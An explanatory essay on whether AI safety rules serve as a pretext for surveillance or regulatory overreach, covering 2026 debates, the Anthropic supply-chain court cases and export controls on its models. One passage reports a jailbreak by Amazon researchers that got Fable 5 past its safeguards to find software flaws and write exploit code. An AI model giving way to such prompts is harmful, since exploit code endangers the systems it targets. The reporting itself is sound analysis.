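# Is AI Safety Policy a Cover for Surveillance or Regulatory Overreach? The Claim and How to Evaluate It

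## What the claim says and who makes it

An AI safety rule is a law, order or official agreement whose stated aim is to prevent serious harm from AI systems, such as cyberattacks, help with building a weapon, or injury to children who use chatbots. Critics from several political camps object that these rules give governments or companies new power to watch, identify and restrict people. Some say this power is the rules' real purpose. Defenders reply that the rules mostly bind a few large companies.

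In May 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former "AI czar", raised the charge as a question on X. He was responding to *Magnifica Humanitas*, a new encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) in which Pope Leo XIV called for robust regulation of AI (Fortune, 2026). The pope wanted a politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Sacks asked what would stop governments given "sweeping power over AI development in the name of safety" from using it to "censor, surveil, and control citizens". He called this "the real alignment problem", playing on the researchers' term for making AI systems do what people intend. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy site, quoted the post with approval, while Tech Brew described it as a lukewarm nod to the pope followed by a warning about Orwell. Sacks's question is about what a later government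 might do with a power that an earlier one created for good reasons, and it includes no accusation of bad faith.

The language had hardened by August, when Sacks warned on the *All-In* podcast of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision, and the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan for a similar AI regulator. *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*, a podcast by Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), discussed the plan that month. Sacks expected the new body to start with voluntary standards and tests, which legislators would later make compulsory. Regulators could then hold open models, whose files anyone can download and run, to the same requirements as closed ones. Nobody can recall an open model after its release,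 so open models might end up "shut off". Sacks did not mention surveillance in this warning.

Sacks made his most vivid comments about surveillance in a third argument. In June he predicted that a government AI could "mass surveil Americans" and bring a Chinese-style social credit system to the United States. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that he was criticizing Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for 50 percent public ownership of AI companies. Quoting the prediction as a criticism of safety testing would misrepresent it.

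*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 2026) is the fullest recent text that openly alleges bad faith. Its publisher, the Foundation for Freedom Online, campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry". The report likens AI safety to social media moderation. It says that people who once advised platforms on disinformation now advise on AI, and that proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would give them influence over "both what these tools say and who can access them". Its evidence is mostly about careers and funding. One example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of possible restrictions on Donald Trump's account, including a seven-day delay on posts, and in 2023 OpenAI named him to a committee on public input into AI rules. Another example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It works with the RAND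 Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the US government.

These links are worth knowing, but they are weaker evidence than the foundation suggests. They show that some people moved from one field to the other and probably took their views along, but not that any particular rule requires too much data collection or that its sponsors had a hidden reason for it. Ovadya's list set out options between a ban and full restoration, so some were milder than the ban. The foundation's main worry is also control of speech, which can happen without surveillance.

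Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, holds a much broader version of the claim. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes his view that people's default answer to existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) is "one-world governance". On this view, someone who wanted to rule the world would talk about such risks constantly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, argues more modestly that many players, including dominant AI firms, benefit from a sense of crisis, and that the growing entanglement of government and industry is the most immediate danger.

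### Critics of particular powers

Civil liberties groups use some of the same words to make a narrower case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends privacy and free speech online, wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee in August 2026 about four bills to protect minors. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) calls many of the bills' goals "laudable" and then examines each provision. The CHATBOT Act, for instance, would require AI companies to offer parents an account with a full record of their teenager's conversations. EFF objects that this archive would attract hackers and litigants as well as parents, and that the bill does nothing about it. EFF would prefer a general privacy law that protects adults and minors alike. In a separate statement of its approach, it asks for protections "tailored to the actual problem".

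EFF doesn't support every safety rule that leaves users alone. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia told a House subcommittee in June that Congress should require more transparency and pass "carefully targeted laws that address true AI risks". In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), he also argued that companies should be free to release new models without government permission. On that point, EFF is closer to Sacks than to the companies that ask for mandatory testing.

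Fight for the Future, a civil liberties group, had used the phrase "Trojan horse" four months before Sacks did, in *A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks* (2026). It was attacking the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would make chatbot users prove their age. EFF opposed the same bill while granting that there are "legitimate concerns about transparency and accountability in AI", and noted in a later post that everyone would have to prove who they are to keep minors away from certain chatbots. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* reaches a similar conclusion. Fight for the Future's spokesman, Jibran Ludwig, included the qualifier "Whether malicious or careless", which most other critics leave out, so the group's objection holds even if every sponsor of the bill means well.

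### The defenders' answer and the counter-charge

Defenders reply that most AI safety rules apply to companies and models and hardly mention private individuals. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a version of this argument in August 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei said many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only cutting-edge models. In June, according to Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, Amodei had compared those models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry anyone.

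The comparison with aircraft certification partly supports the defenders. Certification gives the state information about the aircraft and none about the passengers. But passengers show identity papers at the airport under separate rules with a different justification, and critics fear that similar rules will accompany AI regulation. The chatbot bills already affect ordinary users, and a rule that binds only companies can still require them to collect information about their customers. Sacks's reply to Amodei, that AI is "too powerful to centralize", raises another problem, because power over a few companies may become power over everyone who depends on them.

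Defenders counter that talk of tyranny protects people who don't want regulation. Fortune (2026) remarked that Thiel's Antichrist looks "exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". A *New York Times* investigation, relayed in KQED's *How Trump's AI Czar Is Benefiting From Policies He Sets*, found that Sacks had helped to shape AI and cryptocurrency policies that benefited himself and his friends; Sacks has rejected the story. Sacks, for his part, has said that Anthropic pursues a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as The Decoder reported. Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry, or part of it, shapes a rule to serve its own interest. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can also use safety practices such as model evaluations to steer regulators' attention, so the word "safety" may serve as cover for less regulation as easily as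 for more. An interest on either side is a reason to check an argument, but it can't settle whether the argument is right.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In 2023 the charge had little influence on policy. OpenAI was asking for licences for powerful models, and governments met for a first AI Safety Summit. By the time the Washington think tank CSIS published *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US federal government was opposing the states' attempts to regulate such models. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, renewed Washington's interest in the subject. On May 21, 2026, Trump put off signing an executive order on AI, and Sacks was reportedly among those who urged the delay. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported that in June the president signed an order under which companies may voluntarily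 share certain advanced models with the government before release. The same month, the administration briefly restricted foreign access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5.

While the government was acquiring a safety role, it was also seeking AI for its own surveillance and military work. Guariglia testified that the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to make its technology available for all purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) recorded a new presidential memorandum that directed military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaced a directive centred on civil rights and privacy safeguards. In an EFF post, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Someone could support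 testing dangerous models but object to this government doing it. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees a "collision course" between security officials who find freely available AI intolerable and people who find the likely restrictions almost as bad.

### Four claims inside one charge

Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about identifiable people or their activity, by a state or a company, to influence, manage or police them. Examples include an intelligence agency gathering private messages and a company recording what its customers type in order to profile them. State and company surveillance easily overlap. A law can order a company to keep records, and, as Guariglia told Congress, American agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers. He added that privacy once depended partly on how much it cost to follow anyone. AI removes much of that cost, because a model can combine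 scattered records into a profile of one person's religion, health and politics. A modest database therefore reveals more today than it would have twenty years ago.

Inspecting a model is not surveillance in this sense, even if the company does not want it. Whether a rule counts as surveillance depends on its details, which are easier to see in a hypothetical example.

Suppose a country passes a Training Register Act. Any company that trains an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations must, within thirty days, tell a government office its name, the amount of computation, the data centre it used and the safety tests it plans. The 10^26 figure is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Computation is a rough stand-in for ability, and a company can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. The Act's stated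 aim is to let officials know who is building frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time, so that they can ask about dangerous abilities early. The Act does not mention users or staff.

A **pretext** is a stated reason for a rule that is not the reason it was adopted. If the Act's sponsors admitted in letters that they never believed in the danger and wanted to embarrass one company whose name would top the list, the pretext claim would be true, even though an honest sponsor would have written the same text. The rest of the charge would still be false, because the register holds nothing about private persons, nobody puts it to a new use, and the office stays within its powers.

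Now suppose the sponsors are sincere, but the Act also covers companies that might hide a large training run by splitting it among many rented computers. It requires every cloud provider to carry out a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which establishes who a customer is before the provider serves them, as banks must. Providers have to keep records of each customer's name and usage, and officials search those records for hidden runs. This is **built-in surveillance**, meaning data collection that a rule explicitly requires or that is unavoidable in complying with it. Suppose too that officials really can't find hidden runs any other way, and that they use the records for nothing else. Then the Act involves surveillance but no deceit, drift or excess. Someone may still think that finding hidden runs isn't worth this much surveillance.

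**Function creep** is the gradual use of a power or a body of data for purposes other than those that justified it. In the original Act, the sponsors were honest and the register held no customer records. Suppose that five years later a new legislature let the tax office use the register to choose companies for audit. The change would be lawful and still involve no surveillance of persons, but the register would serve a purpose nobody mentioned when it began. The same change would matter far more if the register held customers' names. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, gives a real example from China, which it presents as a light requirement that grew into state control. In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms with the state, and in 2023 it required security assessments and registration before public generative AI services could launch.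 This shows that a register can grow, but it is unclear how far the example applies to countries with independent courts and opposition parties.

**Regulatory overreach** means using a regulatory power beyond its legal authority, or more widely than its stated aim requires. Suppose the Act only lets the office keep a list of models. Its officials, sincerely afraid of a new model, refuse to list it until the company changes it, and tell the company that it may not release an unregistered model. They have turned a duty to report into a licensing requirement that no legislature voted for. Their aim is still safety, as stated, and they have collected no information about private individuals.

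### What evidence each claim needs

The four claims are about different things, so they need different evidence.

| Claim | Where to look | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | The motives of those who adopted the rule | Internal records or testimony that give another reason; a text that fits the hidden aim better than the stated one | Sponsors who voiced the same concern before they stood to gain, and who accept changes that defeat the alleged hidden aim |
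| Built-in surveillance | The text, and the steps a company must take to comply | A clause that demands data about identifiable people, or a demonstration that compliance is impossible without such data | A practical way to comply fully without collecting personal data |
| Function creep | The record of use over time | Later uses, amendments or data-sharing agreements that serve a new purpose | Years of independently checked use for the original purpose alone |
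| Regulatory overreach | The legal authority for the power, and the fit between the rule and its aim | A court ruling against the regulator, or a narrower measure that would serve the aim as well | A clear grant of authority, and no narrower measure that would work |

Built-in surveillance is the easiest to check, since a careful reader can often find it or rule it out from a bill's text on the day the bill appears. Pretext is much harder to check. Evidence that somebody profits from a rule proves little on its own, since sprinkler makers profit from fire codes even though fires are a real danger. A lack of incriminating letters doesn't do much to rule out pretext either, because people with hidden reasons seldom write them down.

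A claim that a new rule will lead to function creep can only be a forecast, so it needs evidence about similar powers and about the barriers in the way. Two common barriers are purpose limitation, which forbids using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, and sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Creep is still possible, since a later legislature can repeal the purpose limitation and renew the power, but a critic who predicts it should explain how it would happen despite these barriers.

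By this measure, the public statements raise different concerns. Sacks's question to the pope is about function creep. The August warning is also about creep, from voluntary standards to compulsory ones, and it expresses a fear of overreach against open models. Its Trojan horse image suggests pretext as well, since the Greeks hid their soldiers deliberately. The Foundation for Freedom Online alleges something close to pretext. When EFF and Fight for the Future write about age checks and stored conversations, they allege built-in surveillance and can point to the clauses.

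Evidence for one of these does not support the others. If EFF is right that the CHATBOT Act would create a vault of teenagers' conversations, that has no bearing on whether a testing body for frontier models would spy on anyone. Amodei's point about exemptions for small companies does not address a parent's objection to the vault.

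## Pretext: when safety is not the real reason

Critics who allege pretext rarely have a confession to show, so they usually reason from motive. Their argument has four steps:

1. The sponsors gain from the power that the rule creates.
2. The stated aim does not explain the rule's provisions.
3. Narrower means were available, and the sponsors ignored them.
4. The stated aim is therefore a pretext.

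Gain is the easiest of these to show but, like the sprinkler makers' profits, it proves little on its own, since officials get bigger budgets from almost any rule they run. It begins to matter when the sponsors' behaviour follows the gain more closely than the danger. If a minister calls a new model an emergency, wins the power to restrict it and then loses interest in the model, the critic has some evidence of pretext.

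A mismatch between a bill's stated aim and its provisions is better evidence of pretext. The imaginary Training Register Act required AI companies to report their training runs and planned safety tests. Suppose it also required them to report their senior staff's political donations. That clause would make sense as a means of intimidation, but not as a safety measure. Real bills are seldom so clear. Legislators copy clauses from older laws, trade votes for unrelated provisions and draft badly under deadlines, so an odd provision may have no hidden aim.

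The objection that sponsors could have used narrower means supports a charge of pretext only if the alternative would have achieved their aim without unacceptable drawbacks and they knew about it. The best test is often a proposed amendment, such as one deleting the donations clause. By their own account, the sponsors would lose nothing from that deletion, so they need another explanation if they fight to keep the clause.

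Even when the first three steps hold, pretext is only the most likely explanation. Panic can produce the same facts, because frightened people write sweeping rules. A sponsor who sincerely fears that a model will help people build weapons may, for that reason, demand a record of everything anyone types into it.

Most sponsors also have several reasons at once. A senator can worry about children and also enjoy the publicity. The important question is then whether the senator would have backed the same rule without the less respectable reason. Courts have been asking versions of that question for half a century.

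### How courts look for a hidden purpose

American judges take much of their method from *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A developer wanted to build racially integrated housing for people on low and moderate incomes in a mostly white suburb of Chicago, and the village refused to rezone the land. The Supreme Court held that a discriminatory effect was not enough and that the developer had to show a discriminatory purpose. It then listed where to look for one:

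- how heavily the decision falls on one group
- the historical background
- the events that led up to the decision
- departures from normal procedure
- departures from the considerations that usually decide such matters
- what officials said at the time

Challengers need not prove that the bad purpose was the only or main one. If they show that it played a part, officials must prove they would have made the same decision without it. The developer lost because the village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its usual procedure.

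In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a reason that officials had manufactured. The first Trump administration wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, that his staff had looked for an agency to request it, and that the Justice Department asked only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that the voting-rights rationale "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the decision back. The Court accepted that officials may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one. It also held that the Constitution allows a citizenship question, so Ross might have succeeded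 with an honest explanation.

That test applies to agencies, which must give reasons for what they do. It is harder to show that a whole legislature acted on a pretext, because its members may have voted for the same law for different reasons. The Supreme Court relied on this point in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), when it refused to strike down an otherwise valid law against burning draft cards over what a few members of Congress had said about it.

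Europe has a stricter standard for mixed motives. Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to restrict rights for purposes other than those the Convention allows. *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017) concerned a former prime minister whom Georgia had detained on corruption charges after his party lost power. One night, officials secretly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him about an earlier prime minister's death and a former president's finances. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the original arrest had a proper purpose. But it asked which purpose predominated, and said the answer could change during a long detention. It found, by nine votes to eight, that extracting information had become the main purpose. The close vote suggests how hard it is to weigh one motive against another.

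### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic brought these questions to court after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the military shut out a supplier for fear of sabotage. The designation's stated aim was to protect military systems, so it was not strictly an AI safety rule. But no other dispute over an AI company has produced as much evidence about whether security was the government's real reason.

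The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on August 27. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for military users had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in domestic surveillance. The Department answered that other vendors had raised no such concerns and that no company should have a veto over it.

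On February 24 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on X, where he accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no statute authorized this ban.

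Hegseth's post also accused Anthropic of pretext, saying it had cloaked itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many followers in AI safety, and that its true objective was "to seize veto power" over military operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its two restrictions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, had complained of an "approval role". He later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Department called to ask.

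Lin was deciding claims about free speech, fair procedure and administrative law, but much of her evidence is of the kinds listed in *Arlington Heights*. The order of events was suspicious because Michael's four-page risk memo, the only analysis behind the designation, is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The procedure was also irregular. Department regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering and was still negotiating a contract with the company. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, and he discussed none in his six identical letters. Before February 2026 the Department had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic, and it had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen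 months of vetting. The officials' own words also suggested pretext, since Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

The government's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it and that the Department tests every new model before use. The government then cited the risk that a future version might arrive "poisoned". On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

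Lin found that the stated reasons appeared pretextual, quoting the Supreme Court's warning in the census case against accepting "contrived reasons". She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On mixed motives, she required the government to show that it *would* have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly, not just that it could have. She left the Department free to buy AI elsewhere.

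Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation. Hegseth had issued the two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The statute before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The other, from 2018, is easier to satisfy because it concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government had told the appeals court that the designations were distinct actions and that the California ruling did not decide the second one.

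In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority, over Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, that the Department had "ample support" for its decision to exclude Anthropic. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation then under way had left the Department unsure that Claude would perform when needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

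The two courts therefore disagree about motive as well as statutory wording. Some facts favour the majority. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, and Amodei had argued for AI safety for years without any such response. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued that refusing a contract term may not count as speech at all, but added that a retaliation claim could still succeed.

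But the same ultimatum makes the fear of sabotage harder to believe. A signature would hardly reassure a department that thought its supplier might secretly corrupt the software, and in the California case the government argued that this danger existed regardless of the contract's terms. The evidence is strong that sabotage was not the Department's real worry, but it is less certain whether the Department wanted to punish criticism or to win a contract dispute. It had openly asked for "all lawful uses", and neither ruling shows that its hidden purpose was to spy on Americans.

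The European test might suit this case better than either American ruling. Michael wrote in his memo that a "potentially manageable" negotiation had turned into an unacceptable threat as the talks went on. A judge applying *Merabishvili* could accept that the Department began with a real concern about control of its tools and still conclude that punishment had become the main purpose by February 27.

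The Washington case also raised the question of whether the Department could have used narrower means. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued at the May hearing that a department that dislikes a model can simply not buy it. In the California case, the Department argued that an ordinary refusal to buy would not keep Claude out of its contractors' work. That is a real gap, but Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors.

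The litigation is unfinished, and the second designation stands for now. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objected that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights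 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and AI laboratories

Companies, like governments, can have hidden reasons for supporting safety rules, and economists described such motives long before AI companies asked for regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His paper became the classic account of regulatory capture. Bruce Yandle added a second group of supporters in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was the laws that closed American liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists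 campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition, and the Baptists made the public case that bootleggers could hardly make themselves. Yandle thought that regulation tends to last when it has both kinds of support.

The Baptists in the theory meant what they said, though people sometimes quote it as if it exposed them as frauds. In the AI version, worried researchers and parents are the Baptists and the largest laboratories are the bootleggers. This is what Sacks means when he accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. The mechanism is plausible because compliance costs are partly fixed. If every developer had to pay $2 million a year for outside audits, a company with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford it, while one with $5 million might close. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest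 problem*, drew attention to the timing of large American laboratories' warnings, which come as they lose business to cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since OpenAI was already asking for licences in 2023, before Chinese models were serious competition. The laboratories' better reply is Amodei's point about exemptions for small companies, because a sponsor who wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to exempt them.

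The reply is less effective for large rivals that publish their models. If a rule required developers to withdraw a model that proved dangerous after release, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply in an afternoon, but a company that had published the files couldn't comply at all. Exempting small firms would not remove the first company's advantage over large rivals. Whether the rule is justified depends on how dangerous it is to release a model that nobody can recall, and a company that keeps its model files private might be right about that danger even if it profits from the rule.

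### The mirror charge

Others make the opposite accusation, that companies use the language of privacy and safety to escape oversight. *Anti-Regulatory AI* presents the most developed version of this argument, using two categories that the legal scholar Tim Wu proposed in 2003 to explain how file-sharing networks worked around copyright law. A company uses an "avoidance mechanism" when it designs its technology to make an existing law harder to apply, and a "change mechanism" when it tries to influence future law.

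Meta's end-to-end encryption is an example of avoidance. Meta presented the encryption, which prevents even the company from reading users' messages, as a matter of privacy and safety, but it also spares Meta the cost of answering official demands for those messages. Synthetic data, which a computer generates to stand in for real records, can protect people's privacy and also help a company avoid asking for their consent. In comments on the draft EU AI Act, Google recommended privacy-enhancing technologies and said that prioritizing them would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets.

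In 2024, commenting on a California safety bill, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the science of AI evaluation was too young for prescriptive laws. *Anti-Regulatory AI* treats arguments of this kind as a way to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Critics thus accuse Anthropic both of wanting rules that burden its rivals and of using safety science to delay rules. These accusations could both be true, of different proposals. But a critic who would attribute either support for a law or opposition to it to the same hidden interest needs evidence of that interest beyond the company's position on the law.

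The paper limits its claims by distinguishing pretext, which depends on what someone intended, from framing, which means only that someone stressed some facts and left out others. Much of its evidence concerns framing. It also leaves open whether the technologies protect people, an omission that matters a great deal for encryption. When Meta can't hand over a message, one government loses evidence and another loses a way to spy on its citizens. The design that lets the company avoid a cost also protects its users.

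The argument from motive has the same weaknesses when defenders of regulation use it. A company may save money by objecting on privacy grounds, but that is no better proof of pretext than an official's bigger budget. A narrower request would reveal more. Suppose a regulator offers to test a model on the company's premises, with invented prompts and no user data. If the company still refuses on privacy grounds, privacy doesn't explain the refusal, though the company may have other good reasons, such as protecting its trade secrets.

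### Motive and discretion

Motive matters most where a law leaves decisions to an official's judgment. The supply-chain statutes let the Secretary decide whether an exclusion is necessary and whether less severe measures would be enough. Someone who accepts Lin's findings has good reason to distrust how this Secretary will use that power in the future, and to want a court or another agency to check his reasons before an exclusion takes effect. They also have reason to scrutinize the administration's other discretionary decisions about Anthropic, such as the June export controls on its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although pretext in one decision doesn't prove pretext in another.

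Sponsors' motives are much less useful for predicting the effects of a fixed duty. If a bill requires every chatbot user to prove their age, companies have to collect the same proof whether its sponsors are worried parents or would-be censors. Motives can change the resulting database only if the text gives officials some choice about what to collect or how to use it.

Legislators can also make motive less important by rewriting the power. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the July hearing before Lin, described new language in a defence spending bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Under that wording, a court would only have to decide whether the company was designated for refusing a contract, not whether a Secretary sincerely feared it.

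## Overreach: when a safety power goes beyond its authority

The officials who turned the imaginary Training Register into a licensing scheme had no legal power to do so. Regulators can also overreach with a power they do have, by using it more widely than its aim requires. Suppose instead that the legislature had let the officials suspend any model that endangers the public. One feature of a new model helps people write computer viruses, and the developer offers to switch it off. If the officials suspend the whole model anyway, they overreach even though the law allows the suspension.

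A legislature can fix the first kind of overreach by granting the missing power. The second kind requires a narrower decision, even if the statute allows a broader one. Either kind can occur without a bad motive or surveillance. In 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills because he feared that a strike would cut off supplies to the troops in Korea. His fear was genuine, but the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and had decided against it.

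In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration began controlling when American companies could release their most capable AI models, and critics accused it of both kinds of overreach.

### From a voluntary order to a worldwide shutdown

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank,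 Trump had dropped a plan for 90 days after industry leaders objected.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This provision limits only how officials may read that one section. Later clauses preserve the agencies' existing legal powers and give nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law ten days later without breaching the order's wording, although doing so plainly contradicted what companies had understood.

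Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the technique led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

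At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model "until further notice". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models worldwide.

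The government lifted the restrictions in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. In return, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

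OpenAI had meanwhile been preparing to release GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. The company said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

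By August 1 officials had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but the White House decided not to publish it. People who attended briefings described parts of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, companies would hold the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and keep detailed logs of who used it. Those logs would identify staff who handle an unreleased model, not members of the public. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret.

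### Four tests from the rule of law

In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the day after the shutdown, Frazier (2026) judged Lutnick's order by four principles: publicity, prospectivity, legality and generality. The same principles can help assess the GPT-5.6 request and the August framework.

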